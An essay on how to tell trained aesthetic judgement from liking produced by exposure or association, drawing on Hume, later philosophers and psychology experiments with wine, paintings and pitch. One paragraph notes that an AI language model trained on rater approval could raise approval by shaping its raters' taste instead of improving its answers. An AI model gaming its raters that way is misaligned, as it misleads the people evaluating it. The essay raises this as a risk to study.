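# Telling trained taste from conditioned liking: discrimination, stability and agreement as evidence

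## Trained taste, conditioned liking and the signs proposed to tell them apart

Learning to judge wine, music or writing usually changes what people like. Teachers and critics tend to call the change an improvement, because the learner now notices what a beginner misses. Sceptics reply that the learner has only grown fond of whatever the teacher repeatedly presented. Both things happen, often in the same classroom, and philosophers and later experimental psychologists have looked for signs that distinguish them.

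Suppose Ines and Tom join a wine club in the same week. Both like sweet wine when they join, and after a year of weekly tastings both ask for dry. Ines can now pick out acidity, bitterness and a trace of oak, and her opinion of a wine changes when one of these changes. She can also tell apart two wines from neighbouring vineyards without seeing the labels. Tom can do none of this. He has drunk dry wine every week in good company, heard people he admires praise it, and come to like it. Both would give the same answer on a questionnaire about what they like to drink.

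Ines has a cultivated taste, meaning that training has improved her ability to judge, so her verdicts respond to more of what is in the object. Tom has a conditioned preference, meaning that his liking comes from exposure, pairing or reward, and he can perceive no more than before. Pairing means meeting a thing together with something already pleasant. Repeated exposure can be enough by itself, an effect that psychologists call mere exposure. We can't tell from a preference for dry wine which process has occurred, since both lead to it. We can't tell from sincerity either, since Tom enjoys his glass as much as Ines enjoys hers, and he too can remember a time when he would have sent it back.

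Real judges are harder to classify than these two. A wine course teaches its students to notice more, but it also exposes them to certain bottles and rewards them for praising the right ones, so one person can gain perception and acquire a habit of liking in the same year. Cultivated taste also requires that judges use what they perceive in reaching a verdict. A student might learn to name twenty aromas and still prefer whatever the club taught her to prefer, regardless of the aromas.

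### Hume's true judge

The classic treatment of the problem is David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume wrote it in some haste. According to *Hume's Aesthetics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had withdrawn essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul from a planned book, and he added the essay on taste because his publisher found the remainder too slim to bind.

Hume starts from two common-sense opinions. One is that every feeling is right, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so disputes about taste are pointless. The other is that some preferences are absurd. A reader who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would look as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume accepts that beauty exists in the mind of the person who contemplates a thing, not in the thing itself. He still wants to explain how one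 person's feeling can deserve more weight than another's, and he does so by describing the kind of person whose feeling deserves it.

Hume's true judge has five traits. Delicacy is the power to notice every ingredient in a mixture, however small; a critic without it responds only to the coarser qualities. Practice in the particular art removes a beginner's confusion and hesitation. Comparison of better and worse works keeps a critic from admiring trifles. Freedom from prejudice means considering only the object under examination, and good sense is the reasoning needed to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. The joint verdict of people with all five traits is the standard of taste. Windsor (2023) points out in *Not Circular* that only delicacy belongs to taste proper. Practice and comparison are procedures for improving it, while good sense and freedom from prejudice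 are virtues of reasoning that a judge of art shares with a judge in court.

Hume's account of practice comes close to the modern idea of cultivated taste. Novices have only an obscure feeling about a work and can at most pronounce the whole beautiful or ugly. With experience, they perceive the merits and defects of each part and judge each accordingly. Hume pays much less attention to the possibility that frequent contemplation also makes people fond of what they contemplate, as in Tom's case. He knew this could happen, and in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, as Windsor notes, he allowed that custom, as well as our natural constitution, can fit a form to give pleasure.

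Blind judging, which means judging without knowing the identity, maker or price of the thing judged, is an imperfect modern counterpart to freedom from prejudice. Hume wants the critic to forget friendships and enmities, and hiding the author's name serves that purpose well. But he also wants the critic of an old speech to take up the position of the audience the orator addressed, and a critic can hardly do so without knowing when and for whom the orator spoke. Blind judging withholds that knowledge too. The loss may be small when judging wine but could be serious when judging a poem, so a critic whose verdict changes on learning a poem's date has not necessarily shown a weakness.

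Hume accepted that true judges would sometimes disagree. He thought differences in individual temperament, and in the manners and opinions of an age and country, could lead to disagreements in which neither side is to blame. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. One person loves concision and another loves ornament. Hume considered such preferences innocent and saw no standard that could decide between them, though he thought it an error to condemn every kind of writing except one's own favourite. Two people with cultivated tastes can therefore give different verdicts on the same work without either having judged badly.

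### What the key does

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a large cask that is supposed to be excellent. One pronounces it good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also approves, but notices a taste of iron. People laugh at them both. When someone empties the cask, there is an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

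Hume altered Cervantes's tale to suit his purpose. MacLachlan observes in *Hume and the Standard of Taste* that in the original, one kinsman only touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other just sniffs it, and nobody ridicules them. Hume has both men taste the wine carefully, as ordinary judges would, and he adds the laughter. His changes turn a tall story about astonishing palates into a story about a minority whom the majority disbelieves.

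The key found in the cask is an outside criterion, meaning a correct answer or outcome that can be known without asking the judges. It settles whether there was leather and iron in the wine, whatever anyone tasted or liked. Before the cask was emptied, the kinsmen's reports did not support each other, since one tasted leather, the other tasted iron, and everyone else reported neither. An observer who went by agreement would have sided with the people who laughed at them. Hume adds that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had ever emptied the cask, only harder to prove.

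Most judgments of taste are never confirmed by a discovery like that of the key in Hume's cask. Sverdlik (1986), in *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality*, asks what could play the key's part in a dispute over whether a wine tastes fruity. Wines can taste fruity for many reasons, and a ham can taste smoky without having been near smoke. If one listener calls a Scarlatti sonata bittersweet and another disagrees, they can listen again more carefully, but nothing they could find would settle the dispute. Even if they had proof that the composer meant the piece to be cheerful, the first listener could still say that it sounds bittersweet.

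Sverdlik also objects that, even where there is a key, it proves only that the taint was present, not that it was a fault. The people who laughed could accept that the leather was there and still maintain that it made the wine more interesting. Windsor finds the same gap, since nothing in the story connects the taste of leather with the quality of the wine. An outside criterion can therefore confirm what a judge detects, but the step from detection to merit needs some other support.

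Hume thought that general rules of art could supply it. These rules are observations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages, and he compares producing one to finding the key. Sverdlik reconstructs the procedure using wine:

1. Two drinkers disagree about whether a wine is good.
2. They find a principle that both accept, for instance that a metallic taste is a serious defect, and they confirm it on other wines that both have tried.
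3. The more delicate drinker brings the other to notice the metallic taste in the present wine.
4. The other concedes that the wine is defective, and that his own palate missed it.

The argument deduces its conclusion from a principle and a fact. It can fail at the third step, if the other drinker still tastes no metal. It can also fail at the second, because a drinker who dislikes what the principle implies may stop accepting it. Sverdlik regards this as the more serious difficulty. Neither failure would show whose preference came from training and whose from habit. A drinker raised on metallic wine might well reject the principle, but so might one who had thought hard about it.

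### The circle, and Kivy's reply

Critics of the essay have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. He defines good art as the art that good judges approve, and good judges as those who have the five traits. This is circular if the only way to find out who has the traits is to see who approves of good art. The circularity is also a practical problem for anyone trying to tell Ines from Tom, because a wine school that certifies its graduates for liking the wines it admires will certify both.

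Peter Kivy (1967), in *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle*, replied that the charge of circularity holds for two of the traits and fails for three. Practice means frequent contemplation of beauty, and comparison means setting degrees of excellence side by side, so nobody can tell whether a critic has done either without already knowing what is beautiful or excellent. But people also show good sense, freedom from prejudice and delicacy outside the arts, so we can recognise a clever or fair-minded person without knowing what they think of any poem. Delicacy is harder to recognise this way. Kivy relies on an earlier essay in which Hume connected delicacy of taste with delicacy of passion, a general readiness to be moved by the events of life. Kivy suggests that we can often infer one from the other.

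This last step is the weakest. In the passage Kivy quotes, Hume's evidence for the connection is a remark about women's feelings and their taste in dress. Windsor adds that Hume recommended cultivating a delicate taste as a remedy for people whose passions were too delicate, which would be odd advice if they were likely to have it already. Someone who cries easily may not be good at noticing small details in a painting. Yet delicacy is the trait that matters most here. Tom may be as clever and fair-minded as Ines, but after a year at the club he still can't taste any more than he could before.

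Windsor's own solution begins with works that have pleased people across many centuries and nations, as Homer's have. Their survival identifies them as good without help from any panel of true judges. General rules come from those works, and the rules then show who has delicate taste. For example, a gallery visitor who notices that a disciple's receding hand is too large in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* has perceived something that her companion missed.

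That removes the circle but raises another problem. Caravaggio was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth, and historians commonly credit a critic, Roberto Longhi, with his recovery. Windsor replies that Hume needs only wide and durable approval, whoever prompts it. He also concedes that all the evidence for universal principles of taste comes from within particular cultures, which could have developed differently. This concession matters a great deal for the question of conditioning, because a culture that teaches the same books to every generation also exposes every generation to them and rewards the pupils who admire them. One would expect the books' long success if they are excellent, but also, to some extent, if schooling makes people fond of them.

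Kivy thought that Hume faced a regress even after escaping the circle. Saying that a critic has good sense both describes him and expresses approval of him, so a quarrel over a poem can turn into a quarrel over whether the critic's sense is good. Windsor answers that we can check good sense and fairness against matters of fact. On his account, we still need to explain why these traits should count as merits in a judge of art, and there Hume can only appeal to what everyone would agree on.

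Experimenters can test delicacy without circularity, at least for wine, using a method that philosophers mostly leave aside. A researcher who adds a measured amount of some compound to one of two identical glasses of wine knows which glass is different, and so needs no theory of good wine to find out whether a taster can tell. The test doesn't show whether the compound makes the wine better or worse.

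### Why care what such judges enjoy?

In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why other people should care what true judges enjoy, even if those judges could be identified beyond doubt. A person who is happy with simple ballads already has a source of pleasure, and learning that experts prefer string quartets is no obvious reason to give it up.

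According to *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), Levinson answers that such judges matter to the rest of us only if listening to them will bring us more aesthetic pleasure. In the theory behind this answer, which Riggle (2013) describes in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, ideal critics are people able to appreciate masterpieces fully, and masterpieces are the works that have stood the test of time. The value of any other work lies in its capacity to give such critics experiences worth having for their own sake. Their preferences then point to rewards that other people could also reach. Jeffrey Wieand was more pessimistic. He doubted that people can change their taste very much, and held that the true judges mainly show the rest of us whether our taste is good or bad.

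Kieran (2008) questions whether the rewards carry over. *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* argues that character and life history shape appreciation so much that people are unlikely to know reliably how idealised versions of themselves would respond to a given work. Finer perception can also be a burden. The 2010 essay gives the example of women with four types of colour receptor instead of three, who may see clashing patches where everyone else sees an even colour. Hume granted that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to its owner and his friends, though he thought a delicate taste for wit or beauty was always desirable.

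Levinson's answer also depends on the distinction between Ines and Tom. Tom can promise newcomers that a year at the club will make them enjoy dry wine greatly, and this may well be true, because conditioning produces real pleasure. A convert's report that the training was worth it is therefore poor evidence of cultivated taste. Ines can also claim that the wine offers more to enjoy than newcomers now perceive, and that claim can be tested.

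### Four markers

Hume asked of his true judges, "By what marks are they to be known?", and insisted that this was a question of fact. A marker here is a measurable sign offered as evidence that a judge's taste is cultivated. The research on wine and music judges focuses on four markers.

Discrimination is giving different responses to things that differ. If training has cultivated a taste, the judge should be able to separate samples she used to confuse, whereas conditioning should change which samples she likes without improving her ability to tell similar ones apart. Stability is giving the same verdict on the same thing at different times. When a wine returns unannounced, a cultivated judge should come close to her earlier score, while a conditioned judge should repeat a broad preference, such as dry over sweet, but vary his scores for individual dry wines from one tasting to the next.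 Agreement is similarity between the independent verdicts of different judges. Cultivated judges should converge even when they trained in different places, within the limits of Hume's blameless differences, and conditioned judges should converge mainly with people who had the same exposure. The fourth marker is resistance to irrelevant cues, such as a price tag, that influence a verdict but aren't part of the quality being judged. A cultivated judge should give much the same verdict whether the cue is hidden or visible, while a conditioned judge should follow the cue, especially if it was part of what he learned to like.

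The more these predictions differ, the more useful a marker is for telling cultivated taste from conditioned liking. Suppose nine in ten cultivated judges repeat their verdicts, and eight in ten conditioned judges do too. An observer who thought a judge equally likely to be either, and then saw the judge repeat a verdict, should raise the probability that the taste is cultivated only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If only three in ten conditioned judges repeated their verdicts, the same observation would raise it to 75 per cent. The usual question is whether expert judges score well on a marker, but interpreting the answer also requires knowing how well people would score if they had acquired the liking and nothing else.

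The distinction becomes pressing when approval is the only measure of quality and the system being judged also shapes its judges' taste. Developers of AI language models train and compare them partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and for an essay, a summary or a piece of personal advice there is often no independent way to check which is better. Many of these raters also read what such systems write, and some of their sense of good prose or clear explanation may come from that reading. If approval then rises over a year, the system may have improved, or the raters may have come to like what it produces, and the ratings would look the same in either case. Training on approval favours whatever raises it, whether that is better answers or more compliant raters. *The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about language models and Hume's standard, observes that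 the qualities of a true critic can be judged only in retrospect. A developer choosing between two versions of a model may have a few weeks, compared with the two thousand years over which Homer's reputation was tested.

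## How exposure and association change liking without adding skill

Tom probably came to like dry wine through the weekly glasses and the praise that came with them. Psychologists study these influences separately. They call the effect of repeated contact mere exposure, and the effect of pairing the wine with praise evaluative conditioning. Either can shift a preference within a single laboratory session.

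### Repeated contact

The classic demonstration is Robert Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). He showed students made-up words and characters that looked like Chinese, some once and others up to 25 times, then asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. The more often an item had appeared, the better the meaning they gave it. They also expected to like a man more if they had seen his photograph more often. Most of the effect came from the early repetitions.

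Exposure can increase liking even when people don't remember it. In 1980, William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular octagons on a screen for a thousandth of a second each. When later asked which of two shapes had appeared before, participants were right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But 60 per cent of the time, they preferred the shape they had been shown.

Repetition may increase liking by making a thing easier to perceive, which people then experience as pleasure in the thing itself. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) develop this explanation into a general theory of beauty. On this account, exposure does change perception a little, but perceiving a shape more easily is different from being able to tell it from similar shapes, and only that ability would count towards a trained taste.

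Exposure has a modest effect on liking. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between the two, so exposure accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking. A later meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues (2017) found that liking first rises and then falls with repetition. With art the gain can be very small. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, viewers rated works they had seen in an earlier session 3.4 on average and new works 3.2. When the researchers tested each group separately, only viewers with some training, not the experts, showed the difference, and only for portraits.

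### Pairing with something liked

In a typical experiment on evaluative conditioning, the researcher repeatedly shows participants one neutral face with a pleasant picture and another with an unpleasant picture. Participants then rate the faces without the pictures, and usually prefer the one that appeared with the pleasant picture. They have learned nothing that would help them tell either face from a similar one.

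Hofmann and colleagues combined 214 such studies in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (2010) and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the typical rating of a favourably paired item above about 70 per cent of the ratings of comparison items. The effect was smaller after participants had later seen the item without its partner, and smaller on indirect measures than on people's own ratings.

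Researchers have long argued over whether people must notice a pairing for it to change their liking. Hofmann and colleagues found much larger effects among participants who could afterwards report which items had gone together. But the liking may have shaped the reports, since someone who likes a face may guess that it appeared with something pleasant. The best-known evidence for conditioning without awareness came from a task that Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published in 2001. Participants watch a stream of images for a target while cartoon characters appear beside pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. Moran and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in 2021. They found a small effect when they excluded aware participants by the original rule, and no effect when they used three other rules.

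Unnoticed pairings therefore probably do little to change anyone's taste. But the praise Tom heard could still have changed his, because a person can notice a pairing without realising that it has altered what he likes.

### Impressionists in a lecture hall

Cutting (2003) looked for an effect of mere exposure on people's liking for Impressionist paintings. He took 66 works from the collection of the painter Gustave Caillebotte and matched each with another by the same artist, similar in date, style and subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of all 132 images and found 4,232, in 980 books. He used the counts to estimate how often an ordinary person would have come across each picture.

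Given pairs of pictures, 166 undergraduates preferred the more widely published one 59 per cent of the time. They claimed to recognise fewer than 3 per cent of the images, and recognition did not predict preference. The figure was the same for students who had taken an art history course and those who hadn't. Children aged six to nine chose the more widely published picture only 51 per cent of the time, but they were not choosing at random. Different age groups tended to like the same pictures, apparently those with brighter colours.

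These figures don't rule out quality as an explanation. Publishers may reproduce better pictures more often, and adults may have learned to see that they are better. The children may have lacked this ability as well as the exposure. Colleagues raised this objection with Cutting, who did not believe it "for a moment". He quotes Kenneth Clark, once director of the National Gallery in London, who wrote that his life as a confident judge of pictures might be called "a long, harmless confidence trick".

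Cutting got stronger evidence from an experiment in a course on perception. At the start of each of 21 lectures, he showed a dozen or so of the paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the semester, students saw the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. At a later class, 116 students chose between the pictures in 51 pairs. They preferred the more published picture 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the same pairs in the original group. That share fell in 41 pairs, rose in nine and stayed the same in one. About eight seconds of viewing each less published picture, spread over several weeks, was enough to cancel the preference for the more published one.

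Cutting compared the students with a class from two years earlier. The students ended up almost evenly divided, with no clear preference for the pictures they had seen more. Still, if viewers had been judging quality alone, the showings should have made no difference. Cutting acknowledges that quality could also have affected liking, though he prefers to explain the results by exposure alone. He measured only liking, so the experiment can't show whether the students had also become better at seeing differences between the pictures.

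Cutting concludes that exposure helps maintain a canon. Museums and publishers show certain works, the public comes to like them, and this encourages museums and publishers to show them again. For example, after Caillebotte died in 1894, the French state accepted part of the collection he had bequeathed and refused the rest. The works now in the Musée d'Orsay appeared about 50 times each in Cornell's books, and the others about ten times. Undergraduates preferred the Orsay works to their matched pictures 53 per cent of the time, and the others only 42 per cent. Once Cutting controlled for frequency of publication, being in the Orsay made no difference. But if publishers favour good pictures, controlling for frequency also removes some of the influence of quality, so this analysis can't show that the state chose no better than chance.

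Cutting assumed that the works in the canon deserve their places, and that many works outside it deserve places too. *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, his reply to the philosopher Bence Nanay, lists exposure as one of six influences, along with early purchases by collectors, museum bequests and publicity. Still, his results give experimental support to the doubt that long survival, such as Homer's, is evidence of merit alone.

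### Showing students bad paintings

All of Cutting's pictures were by painters whom critics admire. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) asked how repeated viewing would affect people's liking for worse pictures. Artistic value might explain both why publishers reproduce a picture and why people like it, and repeated viewing might help people appreciate that value. If so, repeated viewing of a bad picture should help them see its faults.

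Researchers chose 48 landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work one reviewer had called a kitsch crime against aesthetics, and 12 by the English Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais. One group of undergraduates saw paintings repeatedly over a semester, much as Cutting's students had. A control group saw each painting once, for six seconds. Both groups rated their agreement with the statement "I like it" from 1 to 10. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* (Sackris, 2021) reports the average ratings as part of a critique.

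| Painter | Control group | Exposed group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 | −0.88 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 | +0.45 (not statistically significant) |

Exposure lowered the students' liking for Kinkade's paintings, though it should have raised it if familiarity were the only influence. Exposure may have given them time to notice something in the paintings that changed their liking. For example, a viewer might enjoy the glowing cottage in the first picture, then notice by the tenth that all the cottages glow in the same way, and like them less for it. The control group preferred Kinkade to Millais, while the exposed group preferred Millais, as most critics would.

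Kinkade's bad reputation is an unlikely explanation. *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms*, in the art magazine Hyperallergic, cites an appendix to the paper showing that more participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade. A bad reputation should also have lowered Kinkade's scores in the control group, where he did better than Millais. The same scores count against a simpler theory, that repetition strengthens whatever people felt at first. Brickman and colleagues found this pattern with abstract paintings in 1972, but the students' first response to Kinkade was mildly favourable, so repetition should have made them like his work more.

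Boredom is harder to rule out. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, ratings often fall when people judge the same images repeatedly, whereas liking tends to rise when they see the images first and judge them later. The students saw the paintings before rating them, so fatigue from constant rating is not the explanation. But the set contained four times as many paintings by Kinkade as by Millais, and the students may have tired of Kinkade's style even if they had not tired of any single picture. Within the exposed group, students gave lower ratings to paintings they had seen five times than to those they had seen once, for both painters, although the difference for Millais was not statistically significant. Overexposure would explain a fall for both painters better than a growing appreciation of good painting, which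 would not explain it.

The choice of painters is a separate problem. Cutting argues that one bad painter cannot represent bad art in general. An experiment would need at least two good painters and two bad ones, all from the same period, with similar results within each pair. Kinkade and Millais worked about a century apart, and something other than merit, such as brightness or sentiment, could explain the different responses. Sackris objects that the experimenters assumed they knew which paintings were bad, and he would have used viewers' first ratings to decide. But that rule would have made Kinkade the better painter, and it assumes that untrained viewers can recognise merit at a glance.

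In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe other paintings they had considered as examples of bad art. They dropped these from their experiment because they had come to like them more, and they reasoned that they should have come to like really bad pictures less. This is a further concern because, if researchers discard every candidate they come to like more with exposure, the remaining "bad" works are more likely to be ones that people come to like less, which repeats Hume's circle in the selection of materials.

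The statistics also give only weak support to the claim that quality matters as well as familiarity. A University of Leeds press release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, gives the number of students as over 100. It quotes Matthew Kieran, one of the four experimenters, as drawing that conclusion from the fall in liking for Kinkade and the rise for Millais. The rise may have been due to chance. More importantly, the claim requires that exposure affected liking for the two painters differently, and a direct test of that difference was not significant. The experimenters blamed the small sample. They were running follow-up studies online in 2013, but Sackris, writing eight years later, still argues from the original figures. The experiment gives fair evidence that exposure can lower liking, but only weak evidence that it does so because viewers detect poor quality.

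### The direction of change

Together, the two studies suggest a test. Conditioning by exposure should raise liking for whatever people see, while cultivation should raise liking for some works and lower it for others, depending on what is in them. The test works best when it compares the change in liking for good works with the change for poor ones. Suppose exposure adds half a point to every painting's rating, and finer perception adds another point to good paintings and takes a point from poor ones. Good paintings will then rise by 1.5 points and poor ones will fall by 0.5. The difference between these changes is 2 points, and it excludes the effect of exposure, which was the same for both groups.

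Liking for poor paintings doesn't have to fall for finer perception to show. If finer perception were worth only 0.3 of a point either way, good paintings would rise by 0.8 and poor ones by 0.2, and the gap of 0.6 would still reveal its effect. For Kinkade and Millais the gap was 1.33 points, but the experiment could not distinguish it from chance. Subtracting one change from the other also assumes that people see both kinds of work equally often. Cutting could have arranged this for his pairs, but it is difficult with a set of 48 Kinkades and 12 Millaises.

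The test fails when exposure comes with praise. Evaluative conditioning can lower liking as well as raise it, so a teacher who admires Millais and sneers at Kinkade could produce the same pattern that is meant to indicate cultivation. Tom might pass for the same reason, since he has come to like dry wine and gone off sweet, perhaps because people at the club laughed at sweet wine. Cutting could isolate exposure because he showed his slides without comment, which few teachers of wine or painting do. An experimenter could avoid this problem by praising half the good works and half the poor ones. Conditioned viewers would then prefer the works that were praised, while viewers who had learned to see more would tend to prefer the good works, whether praised or not.

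Selective liking can also come from the effort of judging. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to prefer more demanding portraits after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after just becoming familiar with them. They may have discovered merits in the portraits or talked themselves into liking them. And if every work in a set is good, as in Cutting's lectures, a cultivated viewer might come to like all of them more, just as a conditioned one would. To know which works viewers should come to like less, an experimenter needs something like Hume's key, such as a flaw deliberately added to one of two otherwise identical pictures. Even then, a viewer might notice the flaw and like the flaw.

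Testing people on works they have never seen may only partly separate skill from the effects of exposure. Nanay argued that Cutting had shown only that people come to like the particular paintings they see, which would leave their judgment of other works unchanged. Cutting accepts the distinction but cites an experiment in which Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc found that repeated exposure to some Chinese characters and polygons also raised liking, by a smaller amount, for new ones of the same kind. Someone who has read a great deal by one author, or from one AI system, could therefore like the next piece more without having become a better reader.

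## What training does to the power to tell things apart

After a year at the wine club, Ines says she notices more in a glass than she used to. An experimenter can check this by giving her wines that differ in a known way and recording whether her answers differ too, without asking what she likes. Of the four markers, discrimination comes closest to the definition of cultivated taste.

### Measuring discrimination

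A difference threshold is the smallest difference that a person detects on some fixed share of trials. Suppose Ines hears two tones, one at 440 hertz and the other slightly higher, and has to say which is higher. She would be right half the time by guessing. She is right on 60 per cent of trials when the tones are 2 hertz apart, 75 per cent when they are 4 hertz apart and 95 per cent when they are 10 hertz apart. If the experimenter sets the criterion at 75 per cent, her threshold is 4 hertz, less than a sixth of the step between neighbouring keys on a piano. A smaller threshold means finer discrimination. A detection threshold is the weakest concentration at which a taster can tell that a compound is present.

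In a triangle test, the taster receives three glasses, two of them filled with the same wine, and picks the odd one out. Someone who tastes no difference will still be right one time in three. Over 12 rounds, such a person would average four correct answers, and would get seven or more about 7 per cent of the time and eight or more about 2 per cent of the time. An experimenter who accepts a 5 per cent risk of mistaking luck for discrimination should therefore require at least eight correct answers. The taster doesn't have to name the difference or say which wine is better, so the test gives no advantage to people with a large vocabulary.

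Yes-or-no questions need more care, because people differ in how readily they say yes. Suppose the experimenter adds an oaky compound to half of the glasses and asks of each one whether it tastes of oak. Ines says yes to 84 per cent of the glasses with the compound and 16 per cent of those without. Tom has learned that people at the club admire oak, and he says yes to 93 per cent and 84 per cent. He finds more of the oak than Ines does, but he also finds it nearly everywhere else. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") corrects for this:

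d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. For Ines, d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2. For Tom it is 1.48 − 0.99, or about 0.5. A taster with a d′ of zero can't tell the two kinds of glass apart, however often he says yes.

Ordinary tasting scores are harder to interpret, because a judge who gives six wines six different scores may be responding to the wines or scoring at random. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index therefore divides a judge's discrimination by the judge's inconsistency.

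### Differentiation or enrichment

Psychologists call a lasting improvement in the ability to sense differences, gained through practice, perceptual learning. In the standard example, from William James, a drinker learned to tell by taste whether a glass of Madeira came from the upper or lower half of the bottle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017), the case counts only if the change lasts, comes from experience and is a change in perception itself rather than a learned inference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Perceptual Learning* adds that such learning can occur with or without feedback, and with or without conscious attention.

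In 1955 the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson used wine to argue about what someone like William James's drinker has learned. They opposed a view they called enrichment, in which the senses deliver a meagre signal and the learner adds to it from memory, association and inference. They argued instead for differentiation, in which the signal already contains more than a beginner uses, and learning means responding to more of it. Claret, burgundy and chianti all taste the same to a careless drinker, but a connoisseur, they argued, has learned to taste and smell more of the chemical differences between them. A genuine connoisseur can show this by consistently applying different names to different wines.

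The two kinds of learning should lead to different mistakes. Suppose Ines knows that a certain white wine usually tastes of oak, and someone pours her a version made without oak. She may taste oak anyway if her experience of it comes partly from memory, but she should notice that it is missing if she has learned to detect it in the wine. Most tasters probably do some of each, and their response to a typical bottle would not show how much.

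In their own experiment, the Gibsons showed people a drawing of a coiled scribble and asked them to pick it out from similar ones that differed in features such as the number of coils. Participants improved with practice although nobody told them whether they were right. Reward or association with something pleasant can hardly explain this, since the experiment provided neither. But Goldstone (1998), in *Perceptual Learning*, a review of the field, credits Geoffrey Hall with a persuasive case that changes in the strength of associations can explain many of the results that psychologists had attributed to perceptual learning.

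Mere contact can also improve discrimination in animals. In 1956 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk reported that rats with cut-out shapes visible from their cages were later better at learning to discriminate those shapes than rats that had seen other shapes. Exposure without teaching can therefore sharpen perception as well as increase liking. Tom may have learned a little from his weekly glasses, and drinkers whose liking grows while their perception stays the same may be rarer than the definition of conditioned preference suggests. A fair test of a wine course would compare its students with people who drank the same wines without the lessons.

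### How practice changes perception

Goldstone describes four mechanisms of perceptual learning. In one, attention weighting, people come to attend more to the features that matter for a task and less to the rest. In one of his experiments, people learned to sort squares into two categories by one property while another was irrelevant. Afterwards, they were better at telling squares apart by the relevant property, especially at the boundary between the categories. Such learning can also make some differences harder to notice. Infants respond at two months to differences between speech sounds that they no longer respond to at ten months if their native language doesn't use those differences. A wine course organised around grape varieties might likewise make students more alert to differences between varieties and less to differences within one.

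Imprinting is the development of internal detectors for things a person meets repeatedly, which makes familiar cases easier to handle. Doctors, for example, diagnose skin disorders more easily when a case resembles one they have seen, even if the resemblance is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A taster tested on the bottles used in her course could likewise do well because they are familiar.

In differentiation, people learn to distinguish things that once seemed identical, as parents do with their identical twins. Unitization instead combines several parts into one unit that a person can recognise at once, as skilled readers do with words. Dog experts seem to recognise breeds as wholes too, since turning the picture upside down impairs their recognition much more than other people's. A critic who grasps the balance of a wine in one sip may be relying on a similar unit, which a test of sensitivity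 to separate compounds would not measure.

Telling people what to look for has had mixed results. In a study of beer, tasting experience made people better at telling beers apart, but learning the vocabulary of beer flavours did not. But in a study of day-old chicks, students with no experience read a page about the differences in shape between males and females, then sorted photographs nearly as well as professionals. Goldstone regards it as an open question whether reading instructions can change perception itself.

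The Brains Blog's *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?* raises the same doubt about wine. A Cabernet might taste different to an expert, or it might taste the same as it does to a novice and the expert might quickly infer what it is. The difference matters less for testing a judge, because a taster who reliably infers oak from the wine itself is still responding to the oak, and her d′ will reflect that. The test has to withhold every other clue, such as the label or the shape of the bottle.

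### Musicians and pitch

In 2007, Roy Patterson asked on a mailing list for hearing researchers whether trained musicians can really discriminate pitch more finely than other people. He understood that musicians thought so, but he doubted that training affected the ears. He thought it more likely to affect the brain, or the words people use for what they hear. Micheyl (2007), in *pitch discrimination performance in musicians*, replied with three published studies that all found lower thresholds in musicians.

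Micheyl, Delhommeau and colleagues (2006), in *Influence of musical and psychoacoustical training on pitch discrimination*, tested 30 classical musicians and 30 non-musicians, none of whom had taken part in listening experiments before. On each trial, participants chose between two sounds, and the procedure adjusted the difference between the sounds to their performance. The non-musicians' average threshold was more than six times the musicians', a gap two to three times larger than earlier studies had suggested. After two hours of practice, the ratio had fallen to about four. The musicians, whose thresholds were already close to those of highly trained listeners in earlier laboratory work, hardly improved.

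The researchers then asked how much practice would close the gap. Eight new non-musicians practised for 14 hours in total, and reached the thresholds of the musicians in the first experiment after four to eight hours. Micheyl noted that individuals varied substantially in where they started and how much they improved.

Eight people reached the musicians' average level with at most a working day's worth of practice. The experiment did not measure their taste in music, but comparing pairs of tones for a few hours would hardly teach anyone why one string quartet is better than another. A fine pitch threshold is therefore poor evidence of a cultivated musical taste, even though musicians have fine thresholds. The result also shows that practice is enough to produce such thresholds, but not that it produced the musicians' own, since people with keen ears may be more likely to take up an instrument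 and keep playing.

### Where the learning lies

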